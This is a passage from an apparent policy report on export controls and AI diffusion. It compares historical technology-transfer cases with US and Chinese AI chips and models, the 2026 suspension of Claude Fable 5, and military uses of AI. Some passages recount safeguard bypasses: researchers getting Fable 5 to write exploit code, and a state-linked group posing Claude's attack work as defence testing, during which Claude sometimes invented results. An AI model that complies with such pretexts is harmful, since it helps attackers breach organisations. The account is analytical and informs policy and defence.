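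Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of who could build the next model. Training on the answers of a competitor's model, or on examples that resemble the tests, can raise a developer's score faster than its ability to do original research. The comparison also omits the better models that leading companies often have but have not yet released.

The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference in scores. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch, reports that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' interest in efficient models partly to this shortage of computing power and partly to government priorities. These developers have become very good at getting high scores from small training runs, but they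 would struggle to run as many large experiments or serve as many customers as their American competitors.

### What cheaper training does to a lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of more efficient training: an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer can get better performance for the same money. The developer with the most computing power also benefits, and can use the added efficiency to reach capabilities that nobody else has yet.

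Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The cost after t months would then be

cost = initial cost × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose that a leading model costs $100 million to train today.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | What $100 million buys, compared with today |
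|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $35 million | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | $12.5 million | 8 times as much |
| 3 | $4.4 million | 23 times as much |

The middle column shows the access effect. After three years, a company or ministry with $4.4 million could train a model as good as today's leading model. The last column shows the performance effect. A developer that still spends $100 million would have the equivalent of 23 times its original computing power. Leading developers have also been spending more on each new model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models has grown by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Even at the lower rate, a leading developer would be spending $800 million after three years, and its effective computing power would have grown about 180-fold.

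The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be from five to 14 months, which would put the third-year cost between $0.7 million and $17 million. The estimate also leaves out the effect of cheaper chips. Later work from Epoch found somewhat faster progress.

Efficiency gains at this rate cannot fully explain how closely Chinese developers follow. Those gains alone would take about 37 months to make up a 25-fold disadvantage in computing power, yet Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average on Epoch's index. Their training runs have grown over time, which accounts for some of the difference. They can also read published research, distil the leaders' models and avoid approaches that others have shown to waste money. The tests may also overstate how far they have caught up.

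Pilz, Heim and Brown are probably right that efficiency alone will not remove the leaders' advantage, but the size of that advantage matters less for some purposes than others. A government that wants to translate intercepted messages needs a model that translates well, and it matters little whether a competitor's model can also prove theorems. Being slightly better than everyone else could matter a great deal, however, for finding software flaws that defenders have missed.

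### Whether a model needs an export licence

Export law has mostly not restricted AI models. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

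The government never enforced these controls, but according to Morrison Foerster, the entry for model weights stayed on the American control list until 19 November 2026.

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, Kolja Brockmann concludes that the control lists many countries share sometimes already cover AI models. A list may control software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, or technology required to reach that item's controlled performance. A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably qualify. Basic learning algorithms are too general to qualify in most cases, and governments usually exempt anything in the public domain, which would include most open-weight models.

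Governments can also use catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items if the buyer intends them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls depend on the exporter knowing the buyer's plans. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that sending a model abroad is an export, and officials are unlikely to see the transfer.

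He recommends that governments explain how they interpret the existing terms and add entries for particularly sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. That seems workable for specialised models but offers little help with a general model that can write a school essay and, with a few different instructions, search a power company's software for flaws.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

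In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a model that was already on sale. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners to defend computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

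On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the claim to Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

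Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It says that several of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the code. The company stood to benefit from this result. If it is correct, the government had stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could do with a Chinese model, which is the old problem of foreign availability.

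On 26 June the department again allowed access to Mythos 5 for what Fortune (2026) describes as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government had used export licensing to change a product that Americans used at home, as it had tried to do with key recovery in the 1990s.

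The legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used its powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that customers who used software remotely were not receiving an export. It had also never required a licence on these grounds for every foreigner in the world. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

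Hosted models are evidently the easiest technology in this history to withdraw. Hundreds of millions of people lost access within hours, without any customs searches. But Americans lost access too, so while the directive was in force it gave the United States no lead over other countries, except during the few days when selected American organisations had Mythos 5.

It may have a more lasting effect on what foreign governments are willing to depend on. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare this with satellite navigation, where American control of GPS led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They doubt that most countries could afford to build their own leading AI models, and suggest negotiating guaranteed access while keeping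 open-weight models in reserve. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI with export controls.

### Limits that developers set

Even without a government order, American developers restrict who can use their models. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not offer its models.

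Anthropic attributes 16 million exchanges to Chinese competitors, which suggests that these restrictions hinder determined users more than they stop them. A customer needs only an account, and can get one through a reseller or under a false name. With an identity check, the developer may still notice strange behaviour and close the account, which it cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights.

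Developers now choose customers one by one for models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. According to Mayer Brown, another American developer released new models in June to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The developer called this a short-term step.

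These limits give selected defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the defenders may have about that long. But most of the partners are American, and a hospital in Portugal may be running the same vulnerable software without access to the model that could find its flaws.

### China's proposal to license weights

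By October 2026, China had become the main source of strong open-weight models. That month, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the ministries' joint Announcement No. 48, also requires companies, with immediate effect, to register exports of these technologies while the government considers the final rules.

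The proposal would require licences to export the weights and source code of certain large models. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would trigger the requirement: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower draft, covering models that reach a threshold and were also trained on "important data".

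No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October, but four had reached two trillion parameters. The difference comes from a common design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, uses 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, it would have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. A threshold based on parameters catches such models, but a developer can avoid it by building one with 1.9 trillion.

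China's approach is almost the reverse of the American directive. Washington restricted the use of a hosted model and did not have to address weights, because Anthropic does not publish them. Beijing would leave most hosted services unrestricted but require a license to transfer weights, which would let Chinese companies serve foreign customers while keeping more of the technology. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), Beijing would also ban some exports outright, including AI that writes malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and services based on models trained on China's most sensitive data.

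The effect on open-weight models depends on how officials treat publication. The announcement exempts technology already in the public domain, so it would not apply to Kimi K3, which has already been released. In ChinaTalk's view, this encourages developers to publish large models before the rules become final. For later models, The Straits Times reports that the government plans automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad.

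On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. The rules will change little if officials routinely approve publication. But they would let Beijing stop the next release, and Alibaba is planning models with five to ten trillion parameters. If Beijing did so, a country that relies on Chinese weights as a backup in case it loses American services would keep its current models but might be unable to get better ones.

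### Armed forces

Armed forces have begun to use the same AI models as civilians, though much of the public evidence concerns trials and purchases. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper about ChatBIT, an assistant for collecting and analysing military intelligence. They had built it by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take back the weights. Soon afterwards it allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use Llama.

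Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used it. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. These reports are good evidence that Chinese military organisations want to use the model, but not that it has helped any unit plan or fight better.

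In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. More than a million people used it within a few months. Many may have been summarising documents, and the number of users doesn't measure whether the department makes better decisions. American forces also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is not public.

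Israel's use is better documented. The Associated Press found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models almost 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military regularly used them during the war to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and officers then compared the results with its own targeting systems. The AP also reported translation errors. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after reports that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers.

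Small open models may have had the clearest effect on fighting. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, described how Ukrainian developers took publicly available image-recognition models, far smaller than ChatGPT, trained them further on pictures from the front and put them on cheap chips in attack drones. The drone can then steer itself for the last part of its flight if jamming cuts off the pilot. She reported that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, though these figures are estimates from people involved in the programmes and there was no controlled comparison.

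A hosted model has also helped a government carry out attacks without the developer's consent. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators told Claude it was testing defences and left 80–90% of the tactical work to it. The operators succeeded in only a few cases, and had to check the results by hand because Claude sometimes invented them. Most of their other tools were ordinary open-source software. The group still obtained real intelligence, even though Anthropic did not offer Claude in the group's country.

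An army that uses a hosted model is also subject to the developer's conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. An army with an open-weight model avoids such disputes but has to find its own engineers and chips.

### Fast access, slow production

Access to AI models has spread faster than access to any other technology in these cases. Paying customers in most countries can usually use a new hosted model on the day it is released. Chinese, Russian and Iranian users have to get around the American developers' rules or choose a Chinese model, which many do. The most capable cyber models are the main exception and go only to a short list of mostly American organisations.

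A model that was close to the best in the world a few months earlier is available to anyone with the chips to run it. No one outside the companies is known to have the weights of the leading closed models, although a single theft could change that.

Production remains concentrated in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the two countries have about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI. Companies elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, train good models of their own but have far less computing power than the largest American developers. Many more organisations can fine-tune a model that someone else has trained.

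Effective use is the hardest stage to measure. Programmers, translators and customer-service departments use hosted models widely, but most figures count users or requests rather than what users gained. Richer countries use hosted models more, even where the service is free. The most convincing military results so far come from Ukrainian drones with small, modified models, and from a hacking group that had only accounts with an American company.

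## What made technologies spread quickly or slowly

ChatGPT reached most countries within months. Americans waited 19 years for working copies of Arkwright's spinning machines, although a man who knew the machines could rebuild them from memory. Export controls explain only part of these differences in speed, and in most of the eight cases it is hard to say how large a part.

### The eight cases compared

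The table follows one capable group of users or makers in each case. For the older cases, times are in years from the leader's first working product: Arkwright's mill of 1771, the American bomb of 1945, IBM's first System/360 deliveries in 1965, the release of PGP in 1991 and the Predator's first strike in 2001. For AI chips and models, times are the gaps between comparable products. An empty cell means the evidence includes no figure.

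| Case and follower | Main route | Access | Possession | Production | Effective use | Attributable delay, years | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery, United States | Emigrant craftsmen | | 19 | 19 | 38 | 3–4 | Low |
| Nuclear weapons, Soviet Union | State programme and spying | | 4 | 4 | | | |
| Computers, Soviet bloc | Copying and diversion | | A few | 6–7 | | Less than 5, for electronics | Low |
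| Encryption, foreign programmers | Free download | 0 | 0 | 1 | | None for determined users, at most 5 for ordinary ones | Medium |
| Communications satellites, China | Licensed imports and own development | | | | | Most of 6, for launching Western-built satellites | Medium |
| Armed drones, Turkey | Own development after American refusals | | 14 | 14 | 18 | 1–2, for Jordan's purchase | Medium |
| AI chips, China | Licensed sale, rental and diversion | 1–2 | 2 | 5 | | Up to 2, for buying the H200 | Medium |
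| AI models, China and other countries | Hosted services and downloads | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | | 0.05 (19 days), for Claude Fable 5 | High |

The satellite row has no stage times because China was already using foreign satellites and building its own before Congress tightened the rules in 1999. The column for effective use is nearly empty because people count machines and users far more often than they measure results. Even the 38 years for American spinning is a rough marker, because it measures the time until the country had 87 mills.

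The smallest estimate of the delay caused by a control, 19 days, is also the most reliable. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and lifted the restriction 19 days later, and little else changed in between. The other estimates all depend on a guess about what would have happened without the control.

They also measure each control as officials enforced it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that slow procedures and shortages of staff and money currently undermine the American chip controls. Better enforcement of the same rules might have caused a longer delay.

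The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that since the 1970s the main American aim has been to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily significant technology. By that standard, the controls look successful. When the first Soviet-bloc copies of IBM's System/360 appeared, IBM was already selling its next family of computers. TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre chips reached phones about two years apart, so SMIC's five-year lag is more than two generations, but SMIC was almost as far behind before the 2022 controls.

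### Why slow spread does not prove that a control worked

Governments usually control technologies that are already hard to make. Gallagher and colleagues point out that if manufacturing a technology is expensive or needs scarce skills, few countries and companies will make it even without controls. ASML's EUV machine is an extreme example, since no American company makes one even though no embargo prevents it.

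This creates a selection problem for anyone who compares controlled technologies with uncontrolled ones:

observed difference in lag = effect of controls + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose a rival would need five years to make a simple technology and 15 years to make a difficult one. Officials control only the difficult technologies, which delays the rival by two years. The controlled technologies then take 17 years and the uncontrolled ones take five. Someone who attributed the whole 12-year difference to the controls would overstate their effect sixfold.

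Officials also tend to drop controls that have stopped working. They raised the limits on computer exports as ordinary computers reached them, and let American companies sell sharper satellite pictures once foreign companies were selling them. A list of the technologies controlled today therefore leaves out many for which controls failed.

Satellites reduce the selection problem because the licensing rules changed while the product stayed much the same. The effects of those changes are still hard to isolate, because the telecoms slump and the weak euro came soon after the 1999 change, and Congress kept the ban on China after the 2014 change. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks), say the 1999 law contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. But the law took effect in March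 1999, so it cannot have caused most of a fall that began four years earlier.

Any competent programmer could copy a published cipher, so difficulty of manufacture cannot explain why most people abroad went without strong encryption in the 1990s. Low demand, slow servers and an American patent might explain it, but nobody has separated their effects from those of the export rules.

Drones are the most informative of the three cases because we know which governments the United States refused to sell armed drones to and what those governments did next. They had almost nowhere else to buy them before about 2011 and bought Chinese ones afterwards, although the wars that followed the Arab uprisings also increased demand.

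### Five explanations

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is easy to copy | Encryption software, open-weight models | Spinning jennies in France, closed AI models |
| Production needs little know-how | Small drones; in reverse, EUV machines and Libya's centrifuges | The Soviet bomb, Chinese AI models |
| Suppliers exist outside the control | Armed drones after 2011, European satellites; in reverse, EUV machines | Strong encryption for ordinary users |
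| The civilian market is large | Encryption, AI models, consumer drones | Nuclear reactors, AI chips, the TB2 drone |
| The follower has high absorptive capacity | Pakistan's centrifuges; in reverse, Soviet chemical plants and Iraq's drones | The Libyan government's TB2s, jennies in France |

Ease of copying matters only once somebody has released the technology. The weights of a closed AI model are as easy to copy as those of Kimi K3, but the developer does not publish them. After a release, others can also modify and improve the technology. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Ease of copying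 is still not enough if users have little reason to want the technology, as Allen argues of the spinning jenny.

The know-how needed for production explains much of that column in the table, but a determined government can get it faster than the difficulty would suggest. The Soviet Union built a bomb in four years with an enormous state effort and the help of spies. Chinese AI developers follow closely for almost the opposite reason, since much of what they need is in published papers or can be learned from the answers of American models. Slater needed six years to learn his trade, but he brought it across the Atlantic in a few months. The speed at which a technology spreads therefore depends as much on how the know-how travels as on how much of it production requires.

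The number of suppliers not covered by an export control best explains how quickly a refused buyer gets something comparable. Krige and Daniels argue that controls work only if every producer complies, and that allies may resent having to. They quote a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism". At the time, some Europeans suspected that the controls protected American firms from Western competitors. Controls can also affect companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 chip rule will disrupt the business of chip designers based in Israel unless they already have American approval.

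A foreign supplier also has to offer something buyers will use. Hundreds of foreign encryption products did little for people who used whatever encryption came with their American browser. The satellites that Thales described as having no American parts turned out to contain some, so they were a weaker alternative than they seemed.

A large civilian market helps a technology spread by giving companies a reason to sell abroad and by attracting imitators. It also slows the spread by letting the leading companies spend so much on research and factories that few others can keep up, as has happened with AI chips. Civilian demand alone doesn't determine how fast a technology spreads. Mechanical spindles had civilian customers from the start but took an average of 117 years to reach a country, while Turkey sold the TB2 drone widely within a few years even though it has hardly any civilian customers.

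Absorptive capacity best explains how well a country uses a technology. It is less useful for explaining when the technology arrives, because adoption lags in the WIPO data depend more on the technology than on the country. The explanation can also become circular if an army's failure is taken as proof that it lacked the capacity. Horowitz gives a similar warning about explanations based on military culture. The Soviet chemical industry is a better test, because it could buy Western equipment openly and still used it poorly. But a supplier can sometimes provide the missing capacity, as Turkey did when it sent pilots to Libya with the drones.

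Eight cases cannot fully separate five overlapping explanations. Encryption was easy to copy, had many foreign suppliers and served a large civilian market, so its quick spread supports all three explanations. The evidence is strongest for outside suppliers because the drone case allows a comparison over time. Neither the physical difficulty of building a Predator nor civilian demand for one changed suddenly in 2011. The main change in supply was that China began to sell armed drones.

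### Licences, refusals and reluctant importers

In several of these cases, licensing helped a technology spread, or open sale left the seller able to restrict it. Under Atoms for Peace, the American government used export permission to promote reactors, and trained the people who would run them. A licence could also bring a Soviet buyer spare parts and repairs. A firm that sells access to a hosted AI model on the open market can withdraw that access faster than any government could recover a machine.

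Refusing to sell a technology has sometimes led the refused country to develop it and become a supplier. Turkey is the clearest example. It had tried to buy armed drones from the United States before Baykar developed the TB2. Gallagher and colleagues say that American missile controls in the 1990s likewise spurred India to develop its aerospace industry. But India had already put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1980, seven years before the Missile Technology Control Regime existed, so the controls may have sped up India's work but did not start it.

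Jin and colleagues looked for a similar reaction to American chip controls. They counted forks on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a personal copy of a software project that a programmer makes in order to change it. Weekly forks rose around major American policy announcements by an average of 0.143 per Chinese-linked language-model project and 0.012 per American-linked one, a difference of about one fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Chinese researchers also turned towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models.

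These results are consistent with restrictions having encouraged China's open-weight models, but they do not prove it. The Chinese government was already promoting open-source software before the 2022 controls. ChatGPT was released less than two months after those controls and was not available in China, which gave Chinese programmers another reason to look for models they could run themselves. The comparison with American programmers cannot correct for influences that were stronger in China.

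Other evidence on Chinese innovation is also divided. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that export controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. That is plausible for software, but it does not show that Chinese companies would have done worse with more chips. The companies keep trying to buy chips, which suggests they do not think having more would have held them back.

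The buyer's government can also slow a technology's spread. By November 2026, Washington had approved the export of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200 chips, but Beijing was keeping most of them out. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays a July report that officials would let companies import fewer than 200,000, for training models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Rising demand for AI explains some of that increase, but mainland companies were paying these prices while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong.

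Chinese companies also sought products that neither the American nor the Chinese government had blocked. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that complied with American export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. A single Chinese company could therefore be buying some Nvidia products through ordinary sales, waiting for import permits for others, and renting still others in Malaysia.

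### How Horowitz's hypothesis fares

Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that technologies with commercial customers generally spread faster than those with only military uses. These eight cases are an imperfect test because all of them involve technologies with both kinds of use. His main military example, stealth, is also of little help because he calls it an outlier that has been uniquely hard to copy. The fairest comparisons are therefore between the more civilian and more military parts of the same case.

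The hypothesis holds up well for access. Companies have a strong incentive to serve foreign customers, and they have sold satellite images, computing time and AI answers around the world soon after they could supply them. Governments are much more selective about offering access to military technology. American nuclear weapons protected West Germany because it was an ally, but non-aligned countries could not buy the same protection.

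There is also evidence, though weaker, that foreign users obtain commercial technologies sooner than military ones. They got encryption software and AI weights much sooner than Turkey got an armed drone. But both are software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and both are more recent than most of the other technologies. Armed drones also spread quickly once China and Turkey sold them, even though that type of aircraft had no large civilian market. This suggests that commercial technologies spread quickly partly because they tend to have more suppliers, and that military technologies can also spread quickly if enough countries are willing to sell them.

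The hypothesis does not explain the spread of production well. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, while firms from only five designed and built most of the world's power reactors. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the bomb, since a power company can refuse an expensive or unreliable reactor, while a government that wants a weapon may accept almost anything that works. AI chips have far more civilian customers than reactors or nuclear weapons, but the most advanced chips are still made in only three places.

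In 2018 Horowitz thought that firms in a wide range of countries, including Germany, Japan, Singapore and Brazil, might lead in AI or follow closely. So far, China is the only country close behind the United States. Horowitz had allowed for this possibility, writing that if computing power remained too expensive, most countries would get AI advances only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage.

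He expected that how well an army used a technology would depend on the army's organisation, even if the technology had commercial origins, and the evidence mostly supports this. He also predicted that armies would more readily adopt AI that left powerful positions unchanged, such as software that sorts drone video, than AI that required them to reorganise. The best-documented military uses so far are of the first kind. Israeli units used commercial models to translate intercepted messages, and Ukrainian drones used small ones to finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. There is little public evidence that any army has rebuilt its command system around AI.

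### Conditions for an effective control

Two sets of conditions can help sort these cases. In a 2023 review for the University of Maryland, Gallagher and colleagues listed seven considerations. Three mainly concern whether a control is feasible: whether the technology is hardware or software, how hard it is to make, and how far it has already spread. The other four mainly concern whether a control is desirable: the technology's civilian uses, how it might disrupt international security, who has a stake in it, and how much scientists expect of it. Leung and colleagues wanted the controlling countries to have enough of the market to affect supply, and the item to be tangible and easy to trace. They also warned about the costs to companies.

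| Condition | Proposed by | How it fares in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| A physical item | Both | Right for EUV machines and published software, wrong for hosted models |
| Difficult manufacture | Gallagher and colleagues | Fits EUV machines, but production would be slow anyway |
| Few suppliers, willing to cooperate | Both | The best supported |
| Control before the technology spreads | Gallagher and colleagues | Fits EUV machines, which China never received |
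| Few civilian users | Gallagher and colleagues | Fits enrichment plants; AI chips are a partial exception |

Three years before the American controls on AI chips, Leung and colleagues doubted that export controls would work for most of AI, but they made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to make its processors. They appear to have been right about the exception, since the control on EUV lithography machines has so far been the most successful in this history. They were also right that controls failed to stop the spread of encryption, at least for determined users.

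Both groups expected software to be hard to control. This is true of a file that people can download, but the US government was able to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 within hours because they had never had the file. Gallagher and colleagues noticed that access to quantum computers could be controlled in a similar way, because owners were selling remote access to customers who could not afford a machine. They suggested that governments could work with the providers to restrict this access, which now fits AI better than their general warning about software.

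Their judgements about particular technologies are less useful as a test. They examined five from a US government list and found controls both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic weapons, and only to keep more countries from getting them. They acknowledge that their choice of technologies affected the result. They picked ones that officials already wanted to control or that were at an early enough stage to have chokepoints, so none was likely to fail on both feasibility and desirability. The selection problem also affects the conditions themselves, because difficult manufacture and few suppliers make a control easier to enforce but would keep a technology rare even without enforcement.

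Neither list gives enough weight to whether officials can check what happens after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls rest on the assumption that officials can confirm who uses a chip, detect diversion through other countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities. The same gap existed when American companies promised to report misuse by their own Soviet customers.

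Gallagher and colleagues found that arrangements in which countries accept shared rules and inspections had lasted better than attempts to deny technology, with nuclear safeguards as their main example. They thought denial could still be worthwhile if governments used the extra time to bring the target country into such an arrangement, but saw little sign that the Biden administration was planning this for advanced computing. Nuclear material may be unusually well suited to these arrangements, because it is difficult to produce and inspectors can weigh it. An inspector at a data centre can count the chips, but would find it much harder to tell whether they were training a translation model or one that plans attacks.
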